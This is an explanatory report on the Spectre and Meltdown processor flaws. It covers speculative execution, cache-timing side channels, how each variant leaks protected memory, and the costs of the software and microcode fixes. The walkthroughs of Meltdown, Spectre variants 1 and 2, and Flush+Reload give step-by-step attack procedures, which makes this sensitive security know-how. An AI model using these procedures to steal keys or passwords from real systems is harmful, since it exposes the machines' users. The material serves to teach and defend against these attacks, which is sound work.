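# Spectre, Meltdown and design flaws shared across processor families

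## Processor designs, speculative execution and cache timing

Meltdown and Spectre are security flaws in the way modern processors work ahead of the programs they run. Each flaw lets a program read secrets, such as passwords, that the processor should keep from it. Researchers made the flaws public in January 2018. Project Zero, a security research team at Google, had reported the problem to the chip companies Intel, AMD and Arm on 1 June 2017, according to the team's account (Horn 2018). According to the discoverers' website, *Meltdown and Spectre*, three teams found Meltdown independently and two people found Spectre. Kocher, Genkin and colleagues (2018), in *Spectre Attacks*, put the number of devices with vulnerable processors in the billions, and Fortune (2018) reported that the flaws exposed almost every phone, tablet, PC and server.

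Spectre and Meltdown raise the question of how one flaw can appear in processors from competing companies and in successive products from the same company. They also raise the question of whether governance functions, which are chip features that let an outside party verify or limit how a chip is used, would share flaws of this kind. Both questions depend on the internal design of processors, which is separate from the instructions they accept.

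### Instruction sets and microarchitectures

An instruction set architecture is the set of instructions and rules that software can rely on. Most PCs and servers use x86, most phones use Arm, and RISC-V is a newer, openly published alternative. For example, the rules for an add instruction specify which two numbers the processor adds and which register (a small storage slot inside the processor) receives the sum. They leave how the circuits do the adding, and how long it takes, to the microarchitecture, which is a particular chip's internal design for carrying out the instruction set.

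The division goes back to the 1960s. IBM was selling four lines of computers that could not run one another's programs, and in 1964 it announced System/360, a range of machines that differed in speed and price but shared one instruction set. *On the Spectre and Meltdown Processor Security Vulnerabilities* (Hill, Masters and colleagues, 2019) traces the industry's definition of a correct processor to System/360. Under that definition, every instruction must give the result that the instruction set prescribes, regardless of timing. This let designers aim for speed, low cost or low power. Intel and AMD still compete on microarchitecture, while their chips run the same x86 programs.

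A new microarchitecture is expensive to design, so companies seldom start from nothing. Chips that reuse the same microarchitecture, or large parts of it, form a processor family. A passage that Horn quotes from Intel's manuals gives an idea of how long a mechanism can last. It describes "implicit caching", in which the processor copies data into its fast internal memory although the program may never have requested it. The passage attributes this behaviour to the "P6 and more recent processor families", and Intel introduced the P6 design in 1995. Arm spreads its designs differently, by licensing finished cores to other companies. A core is one complete processing unit, and most chips have several. The Arm Cortex-A57 core that Horn tested was in a Google Nexus 5X phone.

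### Why processors work ahead

Main memory is far slower than the processor. Kocher, Horn and colleagues (2019), in their conference slides for *Spectre Attacks*, note that clock rates had mostly stopped rising by 2004, with the 3.8 GHz Pentium 4, and that memory delays have not improved much either. Designers therefore tried to shorten the average wait for memory and let the processor do useful work in the meantime.

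A cache is a small, fast memory inside the processor that shortens the wait for data by holding copies of what was recently used. *FLUSH+RELOAD*, by Yarom and Falkner, describes experiments on the Intel Core i5-3470, a four-core desktop chip. Each core has 64 KB of first-level cache (L1) and 256 KB of second-level cache (L2), and all four cores share 6 MB of third-level cache (L3). When the processor needs a value, it looks in L1, then L2, then L3, and goes to main memory only if none of them has it. Finding the value in a cache is a hit, and having to fetch it from memory is a miss. After a miss, the processor keeps a copy of the whole 64-byte block, or line, that contains the value, because programs tend to use the same data again soon.

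A short sequence of instructions illustrates what a processor can do during a miss:

```
1   load A from the memory address "limit"
2   add 1 to B
3   if B is not less than A, jump to line 6
4   load C from the memory address "table + B"
5   add C to D
6   ...
```

The program checks that B lies within a limit before it uses B to pick an entry from a table. If the limit is not in any cache, loading it takes over 100 clock cycles according to Horn, and several hundred according to Kocher and colleagues. Line 2 does not need A, so the processor runs it immediately. This is out-of-order execution, in which instructions run as soon as their inputs are ready, whatever their place in the program. Lipp, Schwarz and colleagues (2018), in *Meltdown*, trace the technique to an algorithm that Tomasulo developed in 1967. To keep the program's results in order, the processor tracks unfinished instructions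 in a reorder buffer and "retires" them in program order. A result becomes final only when its instruction retires, so the new value of B stays provisional until line 1 has finished.

Line 3 is harder because the processor needs A to determine whether to jump. Until A arrives, it relies on the branch predictor, the part of a processor that predicts which instructions will run next. If the program has passed this point many times without jumping, the predictor predicts that it will not jump now. The processor saves the state of its registers and goes on to lines 4 and 5. Carrying out instructions before it is known that they are needed is called speculative execution. If the prediction was right, the processor keeps the results and has lost almost no time. If it was wrong, the processor restores the saved registers and resumes at line 6. In that case, lines 4 and 5 were transient instructions,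 which the processor executed but whose official results it discarded.

When a jump's destination varies, the processor must also guess the destination, so it keeps a table of where recent jumps led, called the branch target buffer. Horn found by experiment that Intel's Haswell design looks up entries by only the lower 31 bits of a jump's address, and that a separate predictor for indirect calls also uses a fingerprint of the last 29 branches taken. These shortcuts are sensible, but they allow two jumps in different programs to match the same entry, so one program can change the processor's guesses for another.

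According to Hill and colleagues, Intel's Skylake design can start four instructions per cycle and have 224 in progress at once. If such a processor sat idle for 200 cycles, it would lose up to 800 chances to start an instruction. Programs branch so often that it also could not find 224 instructions to work on without guessing at branches. Hill and colleagues conjecture that simply removing speculation would make it hard to sell a viable fast processor. They offer no measurement to support this, though all widely used processors speculated.

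### Privilege levels and discarded work

A processor runs ordinary applications in user mode and the core of the operating system, the kernel, in a more privileged mode. It enforces this difference in privilege largely through virtual memory. Each program uses its own addresses, which the processor translates into physical addresses using a table that the operating system maintains. The table divides memory into pages and records whether a program in user mode may access each page. Another program's memory normally does not appear in the table, so an application has no address for it.

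Before 2018, according to Lipp and colleagues, operating systems put the kernel's pages into every program's page table so that the processor could enter the kernel without switching tables. On Linux and OS X, those pages covered the machine's entire physical memory. A permission bit on each page kept applications from accessing it. If a program tried to load from a kernel page, the processor raised an exception, which stopped the program and handed control to the kernel.

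These protections govern official results. Designers let processors run ahead of unfinished checks because they expected the processor to discard anything improper before it became official. Kocher and colleagues write that people had assumed such errors had no security implications, and Hill and colleagues write that Meltdown exposed a belief that speculation is a "black box" closed to attackers. That belief was correct for registers and main memory but not for the cache. In the sequence above, a wrong guess at line 3 leaves C and D with their old values, but the table entry that line 4 fetched stays in the cache. The instruction set has no rules about what a cache may hold, so it does not require the processor to remove the entry.

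### Reading the cache with a clock

A program cannot look into the cache directly, but it can time a load. That makes the cache a side channel, a measurable effect from which someone can infer secret data. Side channels are much older than Spectre. Hill and colleagues describe a 1970s attack on the TENEX operating system. TENEX checked a password one character at a time and stopped at the first mismatch. An attacker placed the guess across the boundary between two pages of memory. If the system accessed the second page, the characters before the boundary were correct, so the attacker could find the password one character at a time. The US Department of Defense raised concerns about side channels in its security criteria of 1983 to 1985. According to Hill and colleagues, many computer architects considered them a modest concern for private companies until 2018.

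Both the Meltdown and the Spectre researchers used Flush+Reload, a technique that Yarom and Falkner published in 2014. It requires memory that the attacker and victim share. Such memory is easy to find because operating systems keep a single copy of a common software library and let every program read it.

1. The attacker flushes a chosen line with `clflush`, an x86 instruction that removes the line from every cache level on every core.
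2. The attacker waits while the victim runs.
3. The attacker reads the processor's cycle counter, loads the line, reads the counter again and subtracts. A short time means that the victim used the line during the wait. A long time means that the line had to come from main memory, so the victim probably left it alone.

The attacker has to put ordering instructions around the load in the third step. Otherwise the processor might execute the load and the counter readings out of order and spoil the measurement.

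Yarom and Falkner timed 100,000 loads from L1 and 100,000 from main memory on the i5-3470. Virtually all loads from L1 took 44 cycles, including the timing instructions. Over 98% of loads from main memory took between 270 and 290 cycles, and none took under 200. In an actual attack, the victim's line usually comes from the shared L3 cache, which adds 22 to 39 cycles according to Intel's documentation, so a hit should take around 66 to 83. They set the threshold between hit and miss at 120 cycles. The numbers vary by machine (on a Xeon server chip, a load from memory took around 230 cycles), but the gap between hits and misses remains large.

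Cache timing was enough to steal encryption keys well before anyone exploited speculation. The encryption program GnuPG performed a squaring for every bit of its private key and a multiplication only for the bits that were 1. Yarom and Falkner watched which parts of the program's code entered the cache and recovered an average of 96.7% of the key's bits from a single signature or decryption, with attacker and victim in separate virtual machines. They tested on otherwise idle laboratory machines, which made the attack somewhat easier than it would be on busy ones. The attack also depended on how GnuPG did its arithmetic, and it would have learned nothing from a program whose memory accesses did not depend on its secrets.

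In their 2014 paper, Yarom and Falkner treated speculation only as a source of error. They warned that the victim's processor may load lines speculatively, causing false hits that the attacker must filter out. Four years later, Lipp and colleagues used a toy program to show that such loads could reveal data. The program's first step raises an exception, so its second step should never run. The second step loads from one of the 256 pages of an array, and a data value, 84 in their test, determines which page. When they then timed a load from each page, only page 84 loaded quickly. The processor had run the second step out of order and discarded the result, but the load times still revealed the value. This value was not secret, because the program had chosen it, but Meltdown and Spectre use protected data instead.

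Whether Spectre is a bug is debatable. In their slides, Kocher and colleagues find that each component complies with its specification: the predictor learns from past branches, the processor restores its registers properly, and the caches are allowed to hold the data they hold. An abridged version of the paper, also by Kocher, Horn and colleagues, attributes Spectre to the combination of widely used features rather than to a mistake in any one component. This partly explains how competitors can share a flaw, since a design team can follow the specification, copy nothing, and still build a processor with the same leak.

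### Microcode, roots of trust and governance functions

Several further chip features matter both to the repair of these flaws and to the question of governance.

Microcode is vendor-signed code inside a processor that controls how some instructions work, and the vendor can update it after sale. Hill and colleagues stress that this ability is limited. An update can change how certain operations behave, and hidden switches called "chicken bits" can restrict some features, but neither can change the circuits.

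A root of trust is the component that all later security checks rely on being correct, usually a key and the first code to run. When a computer starts, that code checks the next piece of software before running it, and that software checks the next in turn, so later checks cannot make up for a fault in the root.

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-protected area meant to keep code and data safe even from the machine's operating system. An enclave, as in Intel SGX, is a TEE that protects part of one application. A confidential virtual machine, as in AMD SEV-SNP and Intel TDX, is a TEE that covers a whole virtual machine, so that a customer can rent a computer without trusting the company that runs it.

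Attestation is a signed statement by a chip about which code it is running and in what state. A remote party can check the signature and decide whether to send the chip any secrets. The statement can be trusted only while the signing key stays secret, because anyone who extracts the key can sign any statement.

A governance function uses such mechanisms to control the chip itself. It might prevent the chip from running without a valid licence, measure how much computing the chip does, check the chip's location, or attest to an outside party what the chip is running. The most likely attacker is the chip's owner, who can choose what software runs alongside the function and time that software's memory loads for as long as the attack requires.

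## How Meltdown and Spectre read protected memory

Meltdown and Spectre leak data through the cache, like Lipp and colleagues' toy program, but the data comes from memory that the attacker is not allowed to read. In Meltdown, the attacker's own program loads the protected value, and the processor acts on the permission check too late. In Spectre, a victim program that is allowed to read the value loads it while the processor is following a wrong prediction set up by the attacker. In both attacks, the value determines which line the processor loads into the cache, and the attacker identifies that line by timing memory accesses.

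### Meltdown

Lipp and colleagues assume an attacker who can run an ordinary program on the machine but has no special privileges, physical access or operating system bug to exploit. Suppose another user's password contains the byte 83, the code for a capital S. Because the kernel's pages are in every program's page table, the attacker's program has an address for the byte but is not allowed to read it.

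The attacker first sets up a probe array of 256 pages of 4,096 bytes each, one page for every value that a byte can have, and flushes all of it from the cache. The core of the attack is three instructions, simplified here from the published code:

```
1   load S from the kernel address of the secret byte
2   multiply S by 4,096
3   load from the memory address "probe array + S"
```

When an affected processor executes line 1, it fetches the byte without waiting for the permission check. It raises the exception only when line 1 retires. Until then, the value 83 is available inside the processor, and lines 2 and 3, which were waiting for S, can use it.

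Line 2 computes 83 × 4,096 = 339,968. Line 3 loads the byte at that offset in the probe array, which is the start of page 83, counting from 0. The probe array belongs to the attacker, so the load itself is allowed, and the processor copies the 64-byte cache line containing that byte into the cache. When line 1 retires, the processor raises the exception and discards S and the results of lines 2 and 3, but the cache line stays in the cache.

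The attacker now times a load from the start of each of the 256 pages. The load from page 83 is fast and the other 255 are slow, so the secret byte was 83. The attacker repeats the procedure at other addresses to get the rest of the password, or as much of the machine's memory as time allows.

Lipp and colleagues spaced the values a whole page apart, although 64 bytes would be enough to give each value its own cache line. Processors also prefetch, loading neighbouring lines in case the program needs them soon, and a prefetched neighbour would look like a second hit. Page spacing avoids this because the prefetcher on these chips does not cross page boundaries.

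The exception would normally end the attacker's program after one byte. To avoid this, the attacker can run the three instructions in a copy of the program and let the copy crash while the original does the timing. A program can also install a handler that takes over after an exception. The fastest method uses TSX, an Intel feature that groups instructions into a transaction, which either completes as a whole or has no official effect. A forbidden load inside a transaction cancels the transaction without raising an exception, but the cache keeps the line.

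Lines 2 and 3 sometimes lose a race with the exception, and S then tends to come out as 0. Lipp and colleagues could not tell whether the failed check zeroes the value or the processor continues with a guessed one. On a Core i5-6200U, a laptop chip, the simplest version of the attack read a 0 in 5.25% of cases on average. Repeating line 1 whenever S was 0 reduced this to 0.67%, and using TSX reduced it to 0.008%.

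Nearly all of the attack's running time goes into the 256 timed loads. In their speed tests, Lipp and colleagues therefore extracted one bit of the secret per run, which needs only one timed load. The number 83 has eight bits in binary (01010011), so the attacker needs eight runs with one timed load each instead of one run with 256.

The attacker also has to find the kernel's addresses. Since 2017, Linux has by default randomized the addresses of the kernel and its map of physical memory at each boot. But the random part is only 40 bits long, and the map is as large as the machine's memory. On a machine with 8 GB of memory, an attacker can therefore try addresses 8 GB apart and find the map within 128 attempts, which takes seconds.

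### Processors affected by Meltdown

Lipp and colleagues reproduced Meltdown on nine laboratory machines with Intel chips, two types of Intel server chip in rented cloud machines, and a Samsung Galaxy S7 phone. The attack worked on Linux kernels from version 2.6.32 to 4.13.0, on Windows 10 and on Android. It also worked from inside containers such as Docker, which separate users who share one kernel. Some cheaper hosting companies relied on containers alone to keep customers apart. In such a setting, the researchers read data from a second account that they controlled.

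On the Galaxy S7, Meltdown worked on the Exynos M1 cores, which Samsung designed, but failed on the Cortex-A53 cores, which Arm designed. It also failed on every AMD chip the researchers tried. Yet their toy program worked reliably on AMD and Arm chips, so these processors also run instructions that come after an illegal access. Companies do not publish most of their microarchitectures, so Lipp and colleagues could only suggest explanations. One was that the immune designs check the permission bit before they issue the load.

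In a shorter account published in June 2020, Lipp and colleagues listed most Intel processors as vulnerable, along with all of IBM's Power processors, Arm's Cortex-A75 and some Apple and Samsung cores. AMD's processors were still not on the list, although they run the same x86 instructions as Intel's. The vulnerability therefore depends on the microarchitecture, not the instruction set.

Researchers disagreed about where data must be stored for Meltdown to read it. Horn (2018), in *Reading privileged memory with a side-channel*, lists Meltdown as variant 3, "rogue data cache load", and believed that it worked only on data in the L1 cache. Lipp and colleagues tested this by flushing a value from the cache and letting only a different core reload it. The attack still recovered the value, but more slowly.

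### Spectre variant 1: bounds check bypass

Spectre works on AMD processors too, because the victim program is allowed to make every load that the attack uses. In their slides, Kocher and colleagues compare Spectre to a fault attack, in which someone disturbs a chip's clock or power supply so that a correct program runs incorrectly and leaks a secret. A processor that speculates makes such errors without outside disturbance and then discards the results. The attacker has to cause a useful error and detect what it leaves in the cache.

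Variant 1 needs code like this in the victim program, which Kocher and colleagues give as their example:

```
if (x < array1_size)
    y = array2[array1[x] * 4096];
```

The code might be part of the kernel or a library, and x is a number it receives from an untrusted program. The first line is a bounds check, which ensures that x is within `array1`. The second line multiplies entry x of `array1` by 4,096 and uses the result as a position in `array2`, which serves as the probe array. The code is correct, and if the processor ran it strictly in order, it would never read past the end of `array1`.

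For example, `array1` might have 16 one-byte entries and start at address 1,000,000 in the victim's memory, with a secret byte, again 83, at address 1,500,000.

1. The attacker calls the code several times with values of x between 0 and 15. The check succeeds each time, so the branch predictor comes to predict success.
2. The attacker removes `array1_size` and `array2` from the cache. The secret byte should still be in the cache, for example because the victim has just used it.
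3. The attacker calls the code with x = 500,000. The processor has to wait for `array1_size` to arrive from main memory, predicts that the check will succeed, and goes on to the second line. Entry 500,000 of `array1` would be at address 1,500,000, so the processor loads the secret, 83. It then loads position 339,968 of `array2`.
4. `array1_size` arrives. Since 500,000 is not less than 16, the processor discards the speculative results and skips the second line.
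5. The attacker times loads from `array2` at intervals of 4,096 bytes and finds that position 339,968 is fast.

The attacker has no exception to handle, because the victim was reading its own memory. An attacker without access to `array2` can instead call the code again with a permitted `x` and time the call. If `array1[x]` is also 83, the call tends to be faster because the line it needs is already in the cache.

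Kocher and colleagues observed variant 1 on five generations of Intel processors, from Ivy Bridge to Kaby Lake, on AMD's Ryzen, and on phone chips from Qualcomm and Samsung. On a Haswell laptop chip, speculation ran far enough ahead for the attack to work with 188 simple instructions between the check and the leak. That is close to the limit of the chip's reorder buffer, which holds 192 internal operations.

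These tests used a victim program that the researchers had written themselves. Finding the pattern in existing software was harder, and Horn wrote in January 2018 that he had not yet found an exploitable instance. He created one inside the Linux kernel instead. Linux let ordinary users submit small programs in a format called eBPF, for example to filter network traffic, and the kernel ran them itself after verifying that they were safe. Horn's eBPF program requested an array entry far out of bounds. The kernel checked the request, but the processor predicted that the check would succeed.

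Horn also had to keep the processor waiting for the array's length. The kernel stored the length in the same cache line as a count of the programs using the array. When he changed the count from a second core, the line moved to that core, and the first core had to wait to get the length back. On a Haswell server chip with default Linux settings, this let an ordinary user read kernel memory within a range of 4 GB. On an AMD chip, the attack worked only after he turned on the eBPF compiler, which was off by default.

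An attacker who uses variant 1 therefore needs either to find suitable code in the victim or to put it there. This makes variant 1 less general than Meltdown, but suitable code can take many forms. Kocher and colleagues point out that the mispredicted branch may check an object's type instead of an array's bounds, and that many other instructions may lie between the check and the leak. In the abridged version of their paper, they conclude that a fix aimed at one code pattern is unlikely to be effective.

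### Variant 1 in a web browser

Browsers also run code from strangers when they load web pages that contain JavaScript programs. The browser confines these programs to a sandbox so that they can access only their own data. Kocher and colleagues wrote a JavaScript program for Google Chrome 62 that included its own bounds check. The program trained the predictor with valid positions and then used an invalid one to read memory outside the sandbox.

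JavaScript has no flush instruction, so the program read other addresses until they pushed the target lines out of the cache. This took about 2,000 reads, according to the January 2018 preprint by Kocher and colleagues. Chrome also made its clock imprecise to hinder timing attacks, so the program started a second thread that repeatedly decremented a counter in shared memory. The program could then time a load precisely enough by comparing the counter's values before and after it.

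With these substitutes, a website could read private memory from the browser process running it, including data from any other websites that process handled. Kocher and colleagues tested a single version of one browser and gave no read rate. Still, the demonstration meant that getting a victim to visit a web page could be enough, and an attacker might not have to install anything on the victim's computer.

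### Spectre variant 2: branch target injection

Variant 2 exploits indirect branches and does not need a bounds check in the victim's code. An indirect branch is a jump whose destination the program takes from a register or memory while it runs. If the destination is not in the cache, the processor starts executing at the address the branch predictor guesses.

Programs that take turns on a core, or run on it at the same time, can share its branch predictor. According to Horn, earlier researchers had used this sharing to locate a victim's code in memory. In variant 2, the attacker uses the shared predictor to send the victim's speculative execution to a gadget. A gadget is existing code that leaks data when the processor speculatively executes it with inputs the attacker chose.

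The attacker finds the gadget's address in the victim's memory. The attacker's own program then repeatedly makes a series of jumps similar to the victim's, ending each time with a jump to that same address. The attacker's program can have anything at that address, and the address can even be invalid, because the jump still trains the predictor and the attacker can catch the exception. When the victim reaches its own indirect branch, the predictor supplies the gadget's address, and the processor runs the gadget with the victim's permissions until it determines the branch's true destination.

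The two series of jumps need only loosely resemble each other. On AMD's Ryzen, the predictor used only the lowest 12 bits of roughly the last nine branches. To measure how reliably they could poison a prediction, Kocher and colleagues wrote a victim program that went through a fixed series of 32 indirect jumps. On a Haswell laptop chip, the victim completed the series 2.7 million times per second, and the attack misdirected the last jump 99.7% of the time, compared with 98.6% on a Kaby Lake chip. The effect disappeared when the attacking program and the victim ran on different cores.

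A demonstration on Windows used a victim program that computed a hash, a kind of checksum, from a secret key and the contents of a file. Between computations the program called `Sleep`, a standard Windows function that starts with an indirect jump. At the time of the jump, two registers, here called R1 and R2, happened to contain data from the file, which the attacker could write to.

Kocher and colleagues searched a standard Windows library for a gadget and found two instructions that suited these registers. The first reads four bytes of memory from an address that depends on R1 and adds them to R2. The second loads from the address now in R2. The attacker uses R1 to choose the secret and R2 to set the start of the probe array. The library's programmers need not have written either instruction, because x86 instructions vary in length and a processor that starts in the middle of one may interpret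 the bytes as different instructions.

The gadget does not multiply the secret by 4,096, so nearby values fall in the same cache line and are harder to tell apart. If the four bytes hold the number 83, the second instruction loads from offset 83 in the probe array, which is in the second 64-byte line, along with every other value from 64 to 127. To distinguish these values, the attacker repeats the attack, moving the starting point up by one byte each time. The load first falls into the third line, which starts at offset 128, after a shift of 45 bytes, so the secret is 128 − 45 = 83.

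Variant 2 also worked against KVM, the part of Linux that runs virtual machines. Cloud customers normally have full control of the virtual machine they rent but no access to the memory of the host, the computer it runs on. From inside a virtual machine on a Haswell server, the attack took 10 to 30 minutes to locate what it needed in the host's memory. It then used the host kernel's eBPF interpreter as the gadget to read host memory at addresses the attacker chose. Horn's version depended on the host running a specific Debian kernel, which was already outdated when he published. An attacker would have to redo some of this work for other systems.

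### Read rates and errors

The rates below come from Lipp and colleagues for Meltdown and from Kocher and colleagues for Spectre.

| Attack | Processor | Read rate | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meltdown, secret in L1 cache | Core i7-8700K | up to 582 KB/s | as low as 0.003% |
| Meltdown, secret in L3 cache | Core i7-6700K | 12.4 KB/s | as low as 0.02% |
| Meltdown, secret in main memory only | not specified | up to 3.2 KB/s | not reported |
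| Variant 1, test program | Core i7-4650U | about 10 KB/s | under 0.01% |
| Variant 1, Linux kernel through eBPF | Haswell | about 5,000 B/s | not reported |
| Variant 2, Windows program | Core i7-4650U | 41 B/s | about 2% of attempts, which the attack detects and repeats |
| Variant 2, host memory from a virtual machine | Xeon E5-1650 v3 | 1,809 B/s | 1.7% of bytes wrong or unreadable |

Horn's own figures for the kernel and virtual machine attacks were about 2,000 and 1,500 bytes per second.

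The top rate for Meltdown overstates what an attacker could expect. Elsewhere in the paper, Lipp and colleagues give a maximum of 503 KB/s, and on one Xeon chip the attack ran at 491 KB/s with an error rate of at least 10.7%. They could eliminate errors by slowing the attack to 137 KB/s. Most of a computer's memory is not cached, and Meltdown read uncached data at less than 10 bytes per second on most systems. Special tricks raised this to 3.2 KB/s, but copying 8 GB at that rate would still take about a month.

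Attackers seldom need all of memory, though. A 4,096-bit encryption key is 512 bytes long. At 41 bytes per second, the slowest rate in the table, an attacker who knows where the key is can read it in about 13 seconds, so low speed does little to protect passwords and keys. Finding the key and tailoring the attack to the victim's software are likely to take much longer than reading the key.

### A late check and an exploited prediction

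Kocher and colleagues argue that all parts of the processor comply with the specification during a Spectre attack, partly because the loads fetch data "the victim is allowed to read". In Meltdown, by contrast, the attacker's program loads data that it is not allowed to read, and the processor forwards the data to later instructions before the permission check takes effect.

Lipp and colleagues do not consider this design absurd. Fetching the data while checking the permission saves time, programs rarely try to load kernel addresses, and the processor never commits the result of a forbidden load. But the weakness is in one place, so designers can correct it in new chips. AMD's processors are good evidence that this is feasible, since they speculate and execute out of order but are not vulnerable to Meltdown.

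Lipp and colleagues discuss two possible hardware fixes. The processor could complete the permission check before it fetches any data, but they expected this to slow it considerably because every load would have to wait. Alternatively, it could reserve the upper half of all addresses for the kernel and check permission from the address alone, which they expected to slow it very little. They did not build or measure either design, and in 2018 they did not know whether a microcode update could fix existing chips. In the meantime, operating systems could block nearly all of the leak with kernel page-table isolation, which removes most kernel pages from the page tables that programs use.

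Neither correction would stop Spectre, because Spectre does not violate any page permission. It works because the processor acts on predictions, some of which are bound to be wrong. If processors kept separate predictions for each program, an attacker could no longer train the predictor from another program, as in variant 2. Variant 1 would still work, because the attacker trains the predictor by calling the victim's own code with valid inputs. To remove the cause entirely, the processor would have to wait until it knows which instructions come next. Kocher and colleagues say this would work but would make processors significantly slower. Less drastic measures restrict speculation only at selected points. Retpoline, for example, is a code sequence that keeps the processor from using poisoned predictions for indirect branches.

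Another idea is to let processors speculate but prevent speculative loads from changing the cache. Kocher and colleagues argue that this would not be enough, because almost any observable effect of speculative work can carry information. For instance, on processors that take longer to multiply certain numbers, a speculative multiplication that uses a secret can delay a later, legitimate one by an amount that depends on the secret. They had not implemented this attack, because the cache worked well enough on the processors they tested. In their abridged paper, they describe the software countermeasures as stopgaps and call for instruction sets that specify what information a processor may reveal.

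Meltdown is the easier flaw to exploit. The same few instructions work against any program on a vulnerable machine, because they read the victim's data through the kernel's map of memory. A Spectre attack must be tailored to the victim's software, but Spectre affects far more processors.

Both flaws let an attacker read data but not change it directly. Transient instructions never retire, so their writes to memory never become final. *Speculative Buffer Overflows* (2018) describes a later variant in which the processor speculatively writes past the end of an array, but those writes never become final either. To alter anything, the attacker must use what the leak revealed, for example by logging in with a stolen password or signing a false statement with a stolen key. A leaked kernel address can also help an attacker exploit an ordinary software bug that does allow writing.

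## The fixes: how they work, how they reached machines and what they cost

Vendors could not change the circuits of processors they had already sold, so most of the 2018 fixes use software and microcode to work around the flaws. Some put secrets out of the attacker's reach, and some stop speculation at dangerous points. Others erase what one program leaves behind in the processor before another program runs. Almost all of them give the processor extra work, which can slow a program by a third or have no measurable effect, depending on what the program does.

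Much of the evidence on how the fixes affect performance comes from Behrens's (2022) doctoral thesis at MIT, *Understanding and Improving the Performance of Mitigating Transient Execution Attacks*. It gives the number of clock cycles each main mitigation takes on eight processors, five from Intel and three from AMD. Behrens, Belay and Kaashoek (2022) published the study as a conference paper, *Performance Evolution of Mitigating Transient Execution Attacks*.

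### Kernel page-table isolation

Meltdown depends on the kernel's pages being listed in every program's page table. With kernel page-table isolation, the operating system keeps two tables for each program. The processor uses the full table while running the kernel and a reduced one while running the program. The reduced table lists the program's own memory and only the small part of the kernel needed to enter and leave it. When the attacker's program tries to load the password byte, the processor finds no physical address for it and so cannot fetch it.

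The processor has to switch tables every time it enters or leaves the kernel. Programs enter the kernel through system calls, which are requests such as opening a file or sending data over a network. On an Intel Broadwell server chip, Behrens measured 49 cycles for the instruction that enters the kernel, 40 for the one that returns, and 206 for a switch of tables. Two switches add about 412 cycles to a round trip that otherwise takes 89, not counting the kernel's work.

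On some older processors, each switch also empties the translation lookaside buffer, a small cache of recent address translations, so the processor has to look them up again. Broadwell and its successor Skylake can label each translation with the process it belongs to, which avoids most of this loss.

### Barriers and masks for variant 1

A speculation barrier keeps the processor from running past a bounds check until the check has finished. On x86, programmers use the instruction `lfence`, which makes the processor wait until all earlier loads have finished. In the earlier example, a barrier after the check would hold the processor until `array1_size` arrived and the check rejected 500,000 as out of bounds. But the processor also waits when x is valid. In a simple loop on Behrens's Intel chips, `lfence` took only 8 to 28 cycles, but the wait can be hundreds of cycles if the array's size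 has to come from main memory.

Index masking is a milder fix. It lets the processor speculate but forces a bad index to zero:

```
if (x < array1_size) {
    x = (x < array1_size) ? x : 0;
    y = array2[array1[x] * 4096];
}
```

An ordinary compiler would delete the second line because it looks redundant, so Linux developers use a macro instead. The macro computes the safe index without a branch that the processor could mispredict. The load from `array1` cannot start until the processor has compared x with the real size, but later work that does not need x can continue in the meantime. If x is 500,000, the processor can at worst load entry 0, which is harmless.

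JavaScript engines can add masks automatically because they keep track of array lengths. Firefox's engine puts a mask before every array access. It protects type checks in the same way, since a processor that guesses an object's type wrongly may read a number as an address. On Octane 2, a JavaScript benchmark, Behrens attributed a slowdown of roughly 4% to index masking and 6% to the type-check protection. The Linux kernel is written mostly in C, which does not keep track of array lengths, so its developers have to find the dangerous places and add barriers or masks by hand, and any place they miss remains vulnerable.

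### Retpolines and predictor controls for variant 2

A retpoline replaces an indirect branch with a return from a function, so that the processor does not use the branch target buffer, which an attacker may have trained, to predict the target. The processor predicts returns from the return stack buffer, a small memory where it stores the return address at each call.

1. The retpoline calls a short routine. The processor notes the address after the call, where the retpoline has an endless loop.
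2. The routine overwrites the return address saved in main memory with the jump's real destination.
3. The routine returns. The processor predicts the address it noted in step 1 and speculates into the loop, where there is nothing to leak.
4. The processor reads the real return address from memory, abandons the loop and goes to the correct destination.

A compiler inserts this sequence, so whoever distributes the kernel, or any other program that needs the protection, must recompile it. The protection deprives the processor of useful predictions for indirect branches. Behrens measured 13 to 50 extra cycles per branch, compared with 1 to 30 for an unprotected one. AMD preferred a shorter version, which put a barrier before an ordinary indirect jump. Intel later found flaws in that version, which led AMD to move to the generic retpoline, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD CPUs See Less Than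 10% Performance Drop From Revised Spectre-v2 Mitigations*.

Microcode updates also gave operating systems new controls over the predictor. Indirect Branch Restricted Speculation (IBRS) keeps branches in user mode from influencing predictions in the kernel. The original version requires the kernel to write to a special register on every entry. Behrens found that it also turned off indirect branch prediction on the older Intel chips, even for ordinary programs. Linux developers considered the slowdown unacceptable and chose retpolines. Intel then built enhanced IBRS into its hardware. Of the chips Behrens tested, Cascade Lake (2019) was the first to have it. The kernel turns it on once at boot, and it added at most one cycle per indirect branch.

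IBRS protects the kernel from programs. To protect programs from each other, the kernel uses the Indirect Branch Prediction Barrier (IBPB), which prevents earlier branch predictor training from affecting the next program. The barrier took 5,573 cycles on Intel's Broadwell but 340 on Cascade Lake, and 7,370 on AMD's Zen but 808 on Zen 3. Behrens suspects that the older chips implement it entirely in microcode and the newer ones partly in hardware.

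Linux also fills the return stack buffer with harmless entries when it switches between programs, so that an interrupted retpoline cannot return speculatively to a gadget. This took 40 to 130 cycles, a small addition to the several thousand that a switch already takes. Even so, Linux kernel documentation recommends avoiding it wherever possible because it reduces performance.

### Clearing buffers and separating threads

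Later attacks took data from other parts of the processor. Microarchitectural data sampling (MDS), a group of attacks from 2019, reads data left in small buffers that hold it on its way to or from memory. Intel's microcode update makes the existing `verw` instruction also clear these buffers, and the kernel runs it before returning to a program. Clearing the buffers took 458 to 610 cycles on the affected chips that Behrens tested.

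Clearing the buffers on leaving the kernel does not help if the attacker runs at the same time as the victim on the same core. Simultaneous multithreading (SMT) makes this possible by letting one core run two threads at once, which share many of the core's internal parts. Disabling SMT prevents attacks from the other thread but leaves each core with only one. Linux leaves SMT on by default even on chips vulnerable to MDS, because its developers judged the risk acceptable given the speed that would be lost.

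Linux developers made a similar choice about Speculative Store Bypass, an attack in which a load executes before an earlier write and reads old data. The only mitigation is a processor mode that prevents loads from doing this. The mode slowed one compute-heavy benchmark by as much as 34%, so Linux applies it only to programs that request it.

L1 Terminal Fault is a 2018 attack that reads the L1 cache on some Intel chips. Linux stops ordinary programs from using it, with little overhead, by avoiding page-table entries with the pattern the attack needs. A virtual machine can write its own entries, however, so the host must flush the L1 cache before running one it does not trust.

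### Site isolation in browsers

In January 2018, browser makers responded to Kocher and colleagues' JavaScript attack by making browser clocks less precise and disabling the shared memory that the attack had used for timing. These changes made the attack harder, but it could still reach other websites' data.

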